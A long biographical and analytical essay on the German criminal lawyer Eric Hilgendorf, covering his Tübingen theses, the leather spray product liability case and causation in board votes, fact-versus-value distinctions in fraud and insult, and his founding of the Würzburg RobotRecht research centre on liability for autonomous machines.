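# Eric Hilgendorf: from legal philosophy in Tübingen to criminal law and robot law in Würzburg

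## Who is Eric Hilgendorf, and how did he reach his chair in Würzburg?

Eric Hilgendorf, born in Stuttgart in 1960, is a German criminal lawyer and legal philosopher. Since the summer of 2001 he has held a chair, a full professorship with its own staff, at the University of Würzburg in Bavaria. In 2010 he founded a research centre there on the law of robots, and he has since sat on German and European bodies that drew up rules for automated driving and AI.

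Criminal law bears on AI because, when a machine that nobody controls step by step injures someone, a court has to decide whether an engineer, a manager or a user committed an offence. German criminal law punishes only human beings, and only for their own fault, so blaming the machine does not answer that question.

### The German academic ladder

Germans write his name as "Prof. Dr. Dr. Eric Hilgendorf" because he is a professor with two doctorates, one in philosophy and one in law. His profession does not require a second doctorate, which takes another thesis and examination.

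The ordinary path to a German law professorship is long. Humanities students in Hilgendorf's day finished with a master's degree (*Magister*), whereas law students take a state examination and, after practical training, a second one. An aspiring professor then writes a supervised thesis for a doctorate and, traditionally, a second major thesis for a qualification called the Habilitation, after which the faculty grants the right to teach certain named subjects. The scholar can then become a professor, but only if a university "calls" them to a chair, and this is usually not the university where they qualified.

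The career of Ulrich Weber, a Tübingen criminal lawyer whom Hilgendorf counts as his teacher, follows the pattern closely. *In memoriam Ulrich Weber* (Heinrich, Hilgendorf and colleagues, 2016) includes a speech in which Christian Seiler, the dean of the Tübingen law faculty, described that career. Weber began to study law in Tübingen in 1954, passed the first state examination in 1958, took his doctorate in 1962 and passed the second state examination in 1963. In the early 1970s he wrote a habilitation thesis on how criminal law protects copyright and received the right to teach criminal law, criminal procedure and copyright law. He then left Tübingen for posts in Berlin and, from 1980, Würzburg, a move away that Seiler called usual in university careers. Tübingen called him back in 1989.

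The habilitation is no longer the only route to a professorship. The University of Würzburg's 2026 advertisement for Hilgendorf's successor requires a degree, an aptitude for teaching, a doctorate of good quality and "additional scholarly achievements", but does not mention the habilitation. The university appoints professors as civil servants only up to the age of 52, except in urgent cases. Hilgendorf was 36 when he became a professor in Konstanz and 40 when he moved to Würzburg.

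### Three degrees and a habilitation in Tübingen

Eric Hilgendorf went to school in Ansbach and did his military service near Würzburg, according to the University of Würzburg's online curriculum vitae, *Prof. Dr. Dr. Eric Hilgendorf*. He then studied philosophy, modern history and law in Tübingen, where he also earned all his later qualifications.

The exact years come from Hilgendorf's own list of publications, the University of Würzburg's *Veröffentlichungsliste* (2025). His 1987 master's thesis was a history of how freedom of speech in parliament developed in Germany. In 1990 he earned his doctorate in philosophy with *Argumentation in der Jurisprudenz*, on how legal scholars had responded to analytic philosophy and critical theory. He earned his doctorate in law in 1992 with a study of criminal product liability, the criminal responsibility of people in a company for injuries that its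 products cause. This dissertation won the prize of the Reinhold and Maria Teufel Foundation. All three theses were in print as books by 1993.

In the same year, when he was in his early thirties, he published a criminal law casebook for students and a 33-page survey of recent German legal philosophy in the journal *Philosophische Rundschau*. He also took charge of the literature reports in the *Archiv für Rechts- und Sozialphilosophie*, a journal of legal and social philosophy, and kept that job until 1999. The casebook reached its fifth edition in 2008, and he later split it into three volumes.

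Hilgendorf completed his habilitation in 1996 with a thesis on how criminal law separates statements of fact from value judgements. The habilitation covered criminal law, criminal procedure and philosophy of law. Some biographical summaries give 1997, but the university's curriculum vitae and Hilgendorf's own list both give 1996, as does *Hilgendorf, Eric*, a profile by the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung, a German humanist foundation that he advises. The thesis was published as a book in 1998, which may have added to the confusion.

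It is less clear who supervised these theses. In the preface to the memorial volume, Hilgendorf and three other professors call themselves Weber's "four academic pupils". At German universities, an academic pupil is usually someone who wrote a thesis under the professor or worked as an assistant at the professor's chair. Weber could have been the supervisor, since he returned to Tübingen three years before Hilgendorf's law doctorate and seven years before his habilitation. But the preface does not connect Weber with any particular thesis, so naming him as the supervisor would be a guess.

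Hilgendorf's tie to Weber lasted. He co-edited the volume of essays for Weber's seventieth birthday in 2004, and by 2009 he had joined Weber, Gunther Arzt and Bernd Heinrich as an author of a large textbook on the individual offences. He and Heinrich have continued it since Weber's death in 2013. At the memorial ceremony in January 2015, the four pupils divided Weber's work among themselves, and Hilgendorf took criminal law doctrine, which systematically works out what the law in force requires.

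Hilgendorf also wrote four pieces with the criminal lawyer Fritjof Haft between 1992 and 1994. One returned to parliamentary free speech, the subject of Hilgendorf's master's thesis, and the other three dealt with legal argument, the subject of his philosophy doctorate. A textbook on property offences appeared under both their names as late as 2009. These joint publications are good evidence of a working partnership, but not that Haft supervised Hilgendorf.

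### Konstanz, and a chair with five subjects

Hilgendorf's first professorship, in criminal law and related subjects, began at Konstanz in the summer term of 1997. He became vice dean and dean of studies there in the winter of 1998/99, then dean of the law faculty. The University of Würzburg dates the start of his deanship to the winter semester of 1999/2000. Peking University Law School's *Eric Hilgendorf*, a page about a later visit, gives 2000 to 2001, but the Würzburg date is preferable.

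In the summer semester of 2001 he moved to Würzburg, where Weber had taught in the 1980s. The chair's full title is *Strafrecht, Strafprozessrecht, Rechtstheorie, Informationsrecht und Rechtsinformatik* (criminal law, criminal procedure, legal theory, information law and legal informatics).

Criminal law defines offences and how the state may punish them. Criminal procedure governs how police, prosecutors and courts investigate and try cases. Legal theory is the general study of what legal rules are and how lawyers reason from them; it overlaps with legal philosophy, and German universities use both names. Information law governs data, computers and the internet, while legal informatics studies how computers can be used in legal work. Hilgendorf's work in legal informatics includes a book he edited in 2005 on presenting law visually, an article from the same year on new media in the training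 of lawyers, and online criminal law courses he helped to build for the Bavarian Virtual University.

His habilitation had covered only criminal law and legal philosophy. For the two computing subjects he had publications instead, including a six-part series on computer crime for law students in 1996 and 1997 and a 1997 article on where an offence committed over the internet takes place.

How unusual was the combination? A colleague in the same faculty, Frank Zieschang, holds a chair simply for criminal law and criminal procedure, as the letterhead of the University of Würzburg's *Stellenausschreibung* (2026), a notice for a student job, shows. The titles of Weber's other three pupils, which Heinrich and colleagues list beside Hilgendorf's, are just as compact:

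| Holder | University | Subjects of the professorship |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Hilgendorf | Würzburg | Criminal law, criminal procedure, legal theory, information law, legal informatics |
| Bernd Heinrich | Tübingen | Criminal law, criminal procedure, copyright law |
| Wolfgang Mitsch | Potsdam | Criminal law with juvenile criminal law, criminology |
| Detlev Sternberg-Lieben | Dresden | Criminal law, criminal procedure |

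A few titles can't represent the whole country, but German criminal lawyers have long combined their subject with legal philosophy, so the legal theory in the title would not have been surprising in 2001. The two computing subjects were unusual then, though they seem less so now. By 2025 Brian Valerius, who wrote a 2005 textbook on computer and internet crime with Hilgendorf and Thomas Frank, held a chair at the University of Passau titled "artificial intelligence in criminal law".

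Hilgendorf did not treat the new fields as settled. His chair had included information law in its name for eight years when, in 2009, he published an essay titled "Informationsrecht als eigenständige Disziplin?" (is information law a discipline of its own?). In the subtitle, he described the essay as "critical remarks" on the field's foundations.

### Offices in Germany and abroad

Hilgendorf was dean again in Würzburg, from October 2010 to September 2012. He joined the board of the International Association for Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy in autumn 2006, when the association held a conference in Würzburg on cultural identity and law. He and the constitutional lawyer Horst Dreier edited the proceedings. According to Peking University Law School, his board membership ran until 2010, but the University of Würzburg gives no end date.

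Since 2014 Hilgendorf has been an editor of the *JuristenZeitung*, a general law journal that covers both fundamental questions and current practice. The publisher's page, Mohr Siebeck's *JuristenZeitung (JZ)*, lists him as an editor of the 2025 volume with Matthias Jestaedt, Florian Möslein and Astrid Stadler. Weber had worked for the same journal for decades, first on its staff and finally as co-editor. Hilgendorf also edits the multi-volume *Handbuch des Strafrechts*, a reference work on the whole of German criminal law, with Valerius and Hans Kudlich. These posts are at the centre of the German legal profession, and he writes about robots as an established criminal lawyer rather than as a technology specialist.

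His most durable project abroad is the Chinese-German Criminal Law Teachers' Association. According to the University of Würzburg's *History*, it grew out of mutual visits by Hilgendorf and Genlin Liang of Peking University, who founded it in the summer of 2010. The university's *China Competence Centre* web page gives 2011. The earlier year has more support, since Schuster's *Tagungsbericht*, a report on the second conference in Beijing in September 2013, also gives 2010.

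The association meets roughly every two years, alternating between Germany and China, and several of its conference volumes have appeared in both German and Chinese. The conference topics follow the German theory of what makes an act punishable. The 2015 meeting in Würzburg dealt with unlawfulness, meaning whether an act that fits the definition of an offence had a justification such as self-defence. The 2017 meeting in Hangzhou covered the principle that there is no punishment without personal guilt, and the 2019 meeting in Würzburg covered how the law treats several people who take part in one crime.

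Alongside this work, Hilgendorf taught German and European criminal law at Peking University as a visiting professor in 2013, and the university later made him an honorary professor. He has belonged to the "Global Faculty" of its law school since the summer of 2018, and Renmin University Law School in Beijing gave him an honorary professorship in the same year. He was also a guest professor at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem in 2014. His introduction to medical criminal law, first published in 2016, has been translated into Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Georgian, Turkish and Chinese.

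In 2025 Hilgendorf founded the International Feuerbach Society, named after the jurist Paul Johann Anselm von Feuerbach (1775–1833), who drafted the Bavarian penal code of 1813. That April he organised a conference in Würzburg for Feuerbach's 250th birthday with Markus Hirte of the crime museum in Rothenburg and Arnd Koch of the University of Augsburg (University of Würzburg, *Würzburg conference on Paul Johann Anselm Ritter von Feuerbach*, 2025). He had already written in 2009 about Feuerbach's time as a judge in Bamberg.

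As of December 2026 Hilgendorf still holds the Würzburg chair. In July he, Liang and Frank Schuster ran the Chinese-German association's latest meeting there, listed as the seventh in the programme, the University of Würzburg's *7th Conference of the Chinese-German Criminal Law Teachers Association (CDSV)* (2026). But the university is already seeking his successor, and took applications until 31 August 2026 for a professor to start on 1 October 2027. The new title is only "criminal law and legal philosophy", and the research fields wanted are criminal law, criminal procedure, and the history and central problems of legal philosophy. The advertisement leaves out information law and legal informatics and doesn't mention robots or AI. The faculty may intend to cover those subjects from another post, but the five-part chair seems likely to end when Hilgendorf leaves.

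## What did he argue in his two dissertations and his habilitation thesis?

Hilgendorf's three Tübingen theses deal with legal argument, dangerous products, and the difference between facts and values. In all three, he asks how much of a legal decision people can check and how much rests on a choice.

### How a court justifies its decision

In *Argumentation in der Jurisprudenz* (1991), Hilgendorf studied how German legal scholars took up two schools of thought, analytic philosophy and critical theory. Both offered help with the same problem, which an old case shows well. In 1950 the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), Germany's highest court for criminal cases, had to decide whether hydrochloric acid is a weapon. A robber had thrown it in the victim's face, and the statute set a higher penalty for robbers who carried weapons. The court held that it was one. Its reasoning comes down to this:

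1. A robber who carries a weapon gets the higher penalty.
2. Hydrochloric acid, carried in order to injure someone, is a weapon.
3. This robber carried hydrochloric acid in order to injure someone.
4. So this robber gets the higher penalty.

Analytic philosophers use logic and the close study of language. They can confirm that the conclusion follows and show that the whole dispute is about line 2, which neither the statute nor the evidence supplies. They can also ask what rule the judges are using for the word "weapon", and whether the judges would still follow it in cases involving boiling water or a dog. But they can't determine by logic alone whether line 2 is right.

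Critical theory is the tradition of the Frankfurt School, whose best-known later member is Jürgen Habermas. Its followers ask under what social conditions people accept a justification, and whether power has distorted the result. For Habermas, a norm is right if everyone affected could agree to it in a discussion free of pressure. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy combined the two schools in 1978. He used logic to justify the step from premises to conclusion, and rules of fair discussion to justify the premises. Critics objected that the parties to a trial want to win rather than reach agreement.

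Judging by what he wrote next, Hilgendorf himself was probably closer to the analytic side and wary of attempts to give legal argument an unshakeable foundation. The University of Würzburg's publication list includes his 1995 article on the "transcendental-pragmatic" justification of rules of discourse, the claim that anyone who argues has already accepted the rules of fair argument. The philosopher Hans Albert had attacked that claim since the 1970s, and Hilgendorf published an introduction to Albert's work in 1997.

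### Hans Albert and critical rationalism

Albert (1921–2023) taught in Mannheim and was the leading German advocate of Karl Popper's critical rationalism, which holds that no claim can be finally justified and all should be open to criticism. In the 1960s he defended this position against Habermas in a long public quarrel over the methods of social science.

Hans Albert's best-known argument is the "Münchhausen trilemma", named after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. If someone demands a reason for every claim, and then a reason for that reason, the chain goes on forever, runs in a circle, or stops at a point that the speaker simply declares certain. For example, a judge who calls acid a weapon might say that the provision is there to protect victims from serious injury. Asked why that purpose should outweigh the ordinary meaning of the word, the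 judge might answer that the legislators wanted it to. The judge could then be asked why their wishes should count almost eighty years later, and would sooner or later stop giving reasons.

Albert thought some readings of a statute were better than others. He wanted people to treat their solutions as hypotheses, compare them with rivals and look for consequences that count against them. If acid is a weapon because it can injure badly, so is a heavy ashtray, and a court unwilling to call the ashtray a weapon has a reason to revise its definition. Albert thought legal scholars could work rather like engineers, saying which reading would best serve a given purpose without endorsing that purpose.

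This fits legal scholarship better than it fits courts, because a judge, unlike a scholar, can't leave a question open and may send someone to prison based on a fallible argument. A critical rationalist can point to appeals and published reasons as ways of catching errors, but that defends the procedure without making any single judgment certain.

Hilgendorf remained interested in Albert, editing a volume for Albert's 85th birthday in 2006 and another in 2017 on the influence of critical rationalism on individual disciplines. His introduction has appeared in translation in Tehran and Buenos Aires.

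### Dangerous products in the "risk society"

The law dissertation, *Strafrechtliche Produzentenhaftung in der "Risikogesellschaft"* (1993), is about criminal product liability, which Hilgendorf later applied to machines. The term "risk society" comes from a 1986 book by the sociologist Ulrich Beck. Beck argued that industrial societies had mainly fought over how to distribute wealth, but now increasingly had to distribute the dangers their own industry produced, such as radioactivity or toxins in food. People often cannot perceive these dangers without scientific instruments. Nobody intends them, and nobody seems responsible for them because so many people contribute.

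That is awkward for criminal lawyers, who have to show that a particular person culpably caused a particular injury. They were already debating the problem when Hilgendorf wrote. Prittwitz (1993), in *Strafrecht und Risiko*, recalls a working group on criminal law in the risk society that he and Felix Herzog led in autumn 1990. Some Frankfurt criminal lawyers, above all Winfried Hassemer, wanted to keep criminal law to its traditional core and deal with large-scale risks by other legal means. Hilgendorf put "risk society" in quotation marks in his title, and in the same year he published the article "Is there a 'criminal law of the risk society'?". The quotation marks and the question mark suggest some doubt about whether the sociological term was useful in law.

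German law has no general offence of selling a dangerous product, so prosecutors rely on the ordinary offences of intentionally or negligently injuring or killing someone. To convict a manager, they must prove that the product caused the injury, that the manager had a duty to prevent it and culpably failed to, and that fulfilling that duty would have made a difference. The leading case is the BGH's *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), the leather spray judgment, which came out two years before Hilgendorf received his law doctorate.

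### The leather spray case

From late autumn 1980, a manufacturer of shoe and leather care products received reports that customers had fallen ill after using its sprays. They had coughs, fever and trouble breathing, and doctors regularly found fluid in their lungs. Some went into intensive care, although most recovered soon after treatment.

The company looked for the cause but did not find it. It had raised the share of silicone oil in one spray in 1980, so it reversed the change and later removed the oil. It also went back to its former supplier of fluorocarbon resins, but reports kept coming. In April 1981 it stopped making and selling certain sprays, then resumed after a few days because its own chemists had found nothing.

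At a special meeting on 12 May 1981, the chief chemist told the managing directors there was no sign that the sprays were toxic, and recommended outside research and better warnings on the cans. The directors agreed, and decided to consider a recall only if the research revealed a "genuine product fault" or a "demonstrable consumer risk". The heads of two sales subsidiaries then adopted the decision for their own firms. More customers fell ill. The recall began only in September 1983, after the federal health authorities intervened.

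The regional court in Mainz convicted four managers. It treated four early injuries as negligent and 38 injuries after the meeting as intentional, because by then the managers knew of the danger and accepted it. Two of the managers received suspended prison sentences of eighteen months. The BGH upheld the findings of guilt against all four but corrected how the lower court had counted the offences. It acquitted the chief chemist, whom the lower court had convicted of aiding the managers.

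Nobody had identified the harmful substance in the spray, but the BGH held that the prosecution could still prove that the spray had caused the illnesses, provided the trial court had ruled out every other plausible cause. The trial judges had found that the illnesses followed strikingly similar courses, that none of the victims had misused the spray, and that animals exposed to the same formulas had developed comparable lung damage. It did not help the defence that some victims smoked or had allergies, because such people are a considerable part of the public and a product normally has to be safe for them too, unless it carries a specific warning.

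The obvious worry is that nobody can list every alternative cause. Satzger (2014), in *Kausalität und Gremienentscheidungen*, a survey for law students, argues that if the offence itself requires a known scientific law linking product and injury, the court has evaded the rule that doubts favour the accused. But if causation is a question of evidence, judges may convict once they have weighed everything and have no serious doubt. Satzger accepts this and adds that such proof will rarely succeed. The BGH (1995) soon returned to the issue in a case about wood preservatives, where it set out what courts must establish when scientists disagree.

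In 32 of the 42 cases the can had already reached the shops by the relevant date, so the managers had injured those customers by failing to act. German law punishes an omission only if the person had a special duty to prevent the harm. The BGH held that the managers had this duty because they had put a dangerous product on the market, even if they had not been careless in doing so. The court also rejected an appeal to permitted risk, the doctrine that creating a danger is not negligent if society accepts it for its benefits and the required care is taken. There were too many injuries to attribute to the occasional faulty can that gets through in mass production.

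The criminal lawyer Bernd Schünemann had argued that a manufacturer's duty ends when it loses control of the goods. The BGH replied that the manufacturer receives the complaints, and that dealers and customers are most likely to heed a warning from it. New labels could not reach cans already sold, so the managers had to seek a recall without waiting for the authorities to demand one.

### A vote that would have passed anyway

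Each director still had a clever defence, because he could not order a recall alone and the others would have outvoted him if he had proposed one. The usual test for causation is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. By that test, no single director caused the harm, although together they plainly did.

Hilgendorf took this up in a 1994 article in the *Neue Zeitschrift für Strafrecht*. Satzger credits him with separating two causal links. The first, from the board's decision to the injury, is easy to establish in the usual way. The second, from each member's vote to the board's decision, is harder. In Satzger's simplified version, five directors decide whether to sell the spray, three votes are enough, and four vote in favour. Each of the four can then say that the other three votes would have been enough.

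For the injuries after the meeting, the BGH treated the directors as co-perpetrators, people who commit an offence together under a shared decision and are each responsible for what the others did. Ingeborg Puppe, a criminal lawyer in Bonn, had called this a trick because she thought a co-perpetrator must also have helped cause the harm. Satzger answers her with a point from Hilgendorf's article, that it is enough if the co-perpetrators' acts together caused the harm.

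That seems right for a real conspiracy. If two people agree to poison someone, one poisons the wine and the other the water, and the victim drinks the water, it would be odd to treat the first poisoner as a bystander. But the argument requires a shared plan to commit the offence, and most German lawyers hold that people cannot plan to be negligent together, so it does not cover the four early injuries. For those, the BGH said that each director's inaction was a cause in combination with the others', and that otherwise every director could avoid liability by pointing to his colleagues. Satzger thinks the court reasoned backwards from the result it wanted.

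Puppe (2004), in *Wider die fahrlässige Mittäterschaft*, solves the problem by changing the test of causation. Her procedure starts with a set of facts that was sufficient for the decision and contains nothing superfluous. A vote is a cause if it belongs to such a set and the set is no longer sufficient without it. Take a board of five that needs three votes and decides unanimously:

- Pick one member and any two others. Their three votes are enough to pass the decision.
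- Remove the chosen member's vote. Two votes remain, which are too few.
- So that vote is a cause, and the same holds for every other member.

Each member belongs to six such minimal majorities. The method also works for failures to act, which were the issue in most of the leather spray injuries. If a board of four needs three votes for a recall, any two members can block it by withholding their votes, so each member's withheld vote is a necessary part of some blocking pair.

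Christoph Knauer objected that Puppe simply refuses to count the surplus votes. She replied that her rule against superfluous facts applies to every causal explanation. Her reply is convincing because the rule treats all members alike and each vote is counted in turn.

Puppe also had a practical reason to resist the alternative of extending co-perpetration to negligence. In a Swiss case, two young men each rolled a boulder down a slope without checking who was below. One boulder killed an angler, but nobody could tell whose it was. The Swiss federal court held both men responsible, whereas on the prevailing German view both would go free, since one of them had killed nobody. Extending co-perpetration to negligence in order to convict company directors would also convict both of these men.

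Puppe therefore has the better account of the negligent cases. Her account is compatible with Hilgendorf's distinction between the two causal links, since her test answers the question he isolated. Hilgendorf kept working on causation, with articles in 1994 on drugs that injure patients and in 1995 on the idea that a law of nature must connect a cause to its effect.

### When is a statement one of fact?

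Hilgendorf's habilitation thesis, *Tatsachenaussagen und Werturteile im Strafrecht* (1998), examines factual statements and value judgements in criminal law through the offences of fraud and insult. Fraud requires deception about facts, so a seller who lies about a car's mileage may commit it, but one who merely calls the car beautiful does not. The same distinction helps determine which offence a speaker has committed under the law of insult.

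The Universität Tübingen teaching handout *Beleidigungsdelikte* (2025) defines a factual claim as a statement about past or present events or conditions that is open to proof, such as "A committed fraud". A value judgement is a statement marked by the speaker's own attitude.

A car dealer tells a customer, "My competitor is a cheat", and the customer buys an overpriced car from the dealer. If the dealer has just been talking about altered mileage readings, the customer will take him to mean that the competitor tampers with cars, a claim a court can test. If he has been complaining about the competitor's prices, he is probably just expressing contempt.

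The dealer may have committed fraud against the customer if his remark is a factual claim that he knows to be false, but not if it is a value judgement, however much the customer relied on it. The classification works differently for offences against the competitor's honour. Ingelfinger (2011) explains in his lecture slides, *GK Strafrecht IV*, that the offence of insult covers degrading value judgements made to anyone, but degrading factual claims only when the speaker makes them to the person concerned. A degrading factual claim made to a customer instead falls under a separate offence of defamation, and the dealer can defend himself by proving that it is true. He cannot prove an expression of contempt, so he would have to rely on free speech or a legitimate interest.

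The word "cheat" is difficult because it describes and condemns at once. In *Die Begriffe im Recht*, Puppe writes that only sentences describing a state of affairs can be true or false. That is a good starting point, but a judge still has to decide how much the word describes on a given occasion, so two judges who agree on the definitions can disagree about the dealer.

Hilgendorf had already written in 1993 about what "truth" means in the offences of false testimony. In 2008 he returned to the subject of insult with the lead article in a debate in *Erwägen Wissen Ethik*, a journal that prints replies alongside its main articles. Gunther Arzt, later his co-author, titled his own reply "The disappearance of the criminal law's protection of honour".

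### Should legal scholars keep their values out?

The distinction between fact and value also applies to what legal scholars write. In 2000 Hilgendorf and Lothar Kuhlen published *Die Wertfreiheit in der Jurisprudenz*, on value freedom in legal scholarship. According to the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung, the book was part of a dialogue between the Konstanz law faculty and judges of the BGH. Kuhlen suited this dialogue because the judges in the leather spray case had cited his 1989 book on product liability when they held that the harmful substance could remain unknown.

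The ideal goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. It allows scholars to hold values and to study other people's. Albert, who defended it, distinguished the values scholars study and the values that guide their choice of topic from the value judgements they assert as results. The ideal excludes only the last. A scholar can report that the BGH counts acid as a weapon and predict what will follow if it continues to do so. A scholar who adds that the court is *right* is taking a position and should not present it as a finding. This restraint is partly a matter of honesty, because it lets readers see where expertise ends and reject the author's values without rejecting the research.

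The main objection is that value freedom suits sociologists who observe lawyers, but scholars cannot do legal doctrine without making value judgements. For example, German law treats a killing from "base motives" as murder. Explaining which motives are base requires a moral judgement, and a scholar who refuses to make any has little to offer a court.

Under Albert's engineering model, the scholar can avoid this problem by saying that *if* the provision has a certain purpose, one reading serves it better than another. This works as long as the purpose is settled, but often it isn't. In the leather spray case, the BGH ranked customers' health above the cost of a recall and noted that the sprays made up only about 6 to 8 per cent of the parent company's turnover. It added that the law might be different if customers faced only slight harm and a recall threatened to ruin the company. Many cases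 lie between those two, and a scholar can't work out where to draw the line from a statement of purpose alone. Someone has to weigh health against livelihoods. Value freedom can require scholars to say openly that they are doing so, but it doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

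## How did he come to work on robots and AI?

Hilgendorf spent about fifteen years on computers, the internet and medical technology before he turned to robots. For most of that time he asked, as criminal lawyers do about any new technology, whether offences written for older conduct still cover it.

### Computer crime and the internet

In 1996 and 1997 he wrote a series for students on computer crime, a field that arose from a gap in the law. Fraud requires deceiving a person, and someone who empties an account at a cash machine with a stolen card deceives nobody. The German parliament therefore created a separate offence of computer fraud in 1986.

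His 1997 article on internet jurisdiction deals with the German rule that an offence is committed both where the offender acts and where the harm occurs. The rule works well for a shot fired across a border. But people everywhere can read a web page, so a broad interpretation would make German criminal law apply to much of the world's internet.

According to the University of Würzburg's publication list, he later wrote about electronic payments (1999), the criminal liability of internet providers (2000) and cyberstalking (2003). The textbook on computer and internet crime followed in 2005 and reached its third edition in 2022. In 2010 he wrote about "flaming", or insults on the internet, returning to the offence he had studied for his habilitation.

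A repeated title hints that Hilgendorf saw his work on robots as a continuation of his earlier work on law and technology. His article on electronic payments came from a German-Korean colloquium whose proceedings were called "The law facing the challenges of modern technology". In 2013 he held the first of his Würzburg conferences on technology law, and its proceedings appeared under the same title in his book series on robots.

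### Human dignity and medical technology

The other line of work began in 1993 with an article on the Erlangen case, in which doctors kept a brain-dead pregnant woman's body functioning to try to save the foetus. An article on ectogenesis, the growth of an embryo outside the womb, followed in 1994. He was wary of some arguments in this field, and in 1999 he published an essay on the "misused" concept of human dignity in bioethics. By 2002 he was describing "bio-criminal law" as a new discipline.

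He then joined a research group on human dignity and medical technology at the Centre for Interdisciplinary Research in Bielefeld. He edited two books on the subject, published in 2011 and 2012, with the criminal lawyer Jan Joerden, Felix Thiele and Natalia Petrillo. He, Joerden and Thiele also edited a handbook in 2013.

Like robots, medical implants make it unclear whether a person or a device is behind an action. Some patients with Parkinson's disease have a brain pacemaker, which eases their symptoms with electrical impulses but sometimes increases their sex drive. In 2010, Susanne Beck, then a research assistant at Hilgendorf's chair, asked whether such a patient is responsible for sexually coercing someone. She gave this case as an example of what their new project on robots would study.

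### The wheelchair and the cyclist

Hilgendorf ran the project, "Robotik und Recht" (robotics and law), with Klaus Schilling, a robotics expert who held the Würzburg chair of computer engineering. In April 2010, the Universität Würzburg newsletter article *Rechte und Pflichten von Robotern* announced that the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of research, would provide 200,000 euros over three years. According to Beck, Kusche and Valerius's *Digitalisierung, Automatisierung, KI und Recht* (2020), the funding eventually ran until 2016.

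The newsletter opens with the example of an elderly man who has trouble walking and tells his wheelchair to take him into town. The wheelchair finds the way by itself. When it swerves around an obstacle, it makes a cyclist fall and suffer serious head injuries. Who is legally responsible: the man, the manufacturer or the programmer?

Engineers in Würzburg were developing vehicles to carry old people through pedestrian zones. A group at the university wanted to insure its robotic wheelchair but found no suitable category, so it had to insure the wheelchair as a moped.

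The obvious charge is negligent bodily injury. Prosecutors would have to prove that a particular person failed to take the required care and that this failure caused the injury. In a December 2010 lecture at the Japanese-German Centre in Berlin (JDZB), Beck explained why that is difficult.

The man in the wheelchair entered the destination, but he didn't choose to swerve and probably couldn't have foreseen it. If the law expected him to supervise every movement, a self-driving wheelchair would have little point. But Beck thought it unfair for users to escape all responsibility by relying on a machine they know can fail. If the man could also steer by hand, the court would need to know whether he or the wheelchair was in control at the time. A recorder like an aircraft's black box could show that, but not whether he should have taken over.

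The wheelchair avoided obstacles, as the programmer had told it to. A prosecutor would need to find a specific mistake, such as a missing check for cyclists before a swerve. That may be possible with a simple program, but Beck was thinking of machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. The programmer controls only the original program, while the machines' behaviour also depends on what they have since perceived and which decisions their users have rewarded or discouraged.

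At the manufacturer, the prosecutor has to find a culpable person. Several firms may have supplied the parts and the software. Severin Löffler, a researcher in Hilgendorf's group, told engineers in the trade journal MM MaschinenMarkt (2012) that a malfunction often has several causes, none of which amounts to misconduct on its own.

Beck expected criminal convictions to be rare, because any remaining doubt favours the accused. She was uneasy about this in cases where someone uses an armed robot as a guard. Lawyers generally say that a person who sets up a spring gun, which fires automatically at intruders, has already decided to shoot. Beck considered treating the robot's user the same way, but a robot has more room to decide, and a mistake in its programming might have made it fire.

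The cyclist has a better chance of compensation. Under the German product liability statute, an injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. A manufacturer that relies on one of the statutory exceptions must prove that it applies. Beck and Löffler both thought this might be unfair to manufacturers of robots that change with use. The cyclist would probably disagree, since the manufacturer chose to sell such a machine and knows far more about how it works.

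### Susanne Beck's part

Beck seems to have published on robots before Hilgendorf did. Her article on the basic legal questions of robotics appeared in 2009, a year before the DFG project was announced, and Löffler relied on it in his own article. None of the first 116 essays on Hilgendorf's publication list, which go up to 2010, has robots in its title. Beck and Hilgendorf had already worked together on medical law, and they edited a book on biomedical research in Europe in 2010.

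She was plainly more than an assistant carrying out his plan, but the idea was not necessarily hers. She worked at his chair, and they could have discussed robots long before either wrote about them.

Beck's Berlin lecture was titled "Do we need a robot law?". She argued that, for injuries and damage, lawyers should apply existing law and add rules where it falls short, rather than write an entirely new code. For example, she suggested a public register showing how autonomous a robot is and how much insurance it has. She later became a professor in Hanover but still worked with Hilgendorf as co-editor of the book series that grew out of the project.

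### What drew him to robots?

When the project began, Hilgendorf gave the Universität Würzburg newsletter one reason for it. In the past, he said, a human made the decision and a machine at most carried it out. Now there were intermediate stages where this strict separation no longer worked, so the question of guilt and responsibility arose "in a completely new way". In his view, the field also had few rules, and the debate had barely started.

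In July 2018 he again described robots as a new category of actors and asked whether anyone could hold them responsible. He said science fiction was a good source of ideas because its authors had thought the subject through. He particularly liked Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which artificial intelligences run human society well.

In both years he presents the subject as a new puzzle about responsibility, and doesn't trace it back to computer crime or to his dissertation on product liability. His publications suggest a more gradual route, as does the list of his research centre's activities in his undated slides, *Autonomics*, which starts with internet law, followed by the DFG project. The short biography in *Special Interview on "Robot Law in Europe" with Prof. Dr. Eric Hilgendorf* (Weng and Hilgendorf, 2013) names his main fields as criminal law, data protection, and law and technology.

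The two explanations are compatible. Years of work on computers and medicine would have made him receptive to the subject, and Beck's article, Schilling's machines and the DFG's money help explain why he took it up in 2010.

### The RobotRecht research centre

Hilgendorf founded the research centre at his chair in mid-2010, soon after the project began. Beck and colleagues call it the first of its kind in Germany. It usually consisted of about ten doctoral students working under him.

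Its early work concerned the approval of robots and liability for the harm they cause. In ALMA, a European project on mobility in old age, the researchers examined whether a high-tech wheelchair could be approved. They worked with Audi in 2013, and with Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler in a European project on automated driving from 2014. Other projects dealt with factory work and farming. A collaboration with Bosch followed in 2018.

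Companies came to the centre for advice before their products reached the market. The centre won an award in 2015, and Land der Ideen's notice of the award, *RobotRecht research centre*, praises the centre for explaining legal risks to manufacturers and users early. In his slides, Hilgendorf calls law both an obstacle to new technology and a possible "technology booster".

Lawyers who talk to engineers are less likely to propose rules for machines that don't exist. The drawback of the arrangement is that the centre's partners would be among the possible defendants in the wheelchair case. In 2012 the centre said it wanted to reach rules acceptable to all sides through dialogue with suppliers, manufacturers, users and robotics researchers, a list that leaves out the cyclist. By 2020 Beck and colleagues were describing a more balanced aim, to make the law favourable to innovation but also to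 limit technology where necessary.

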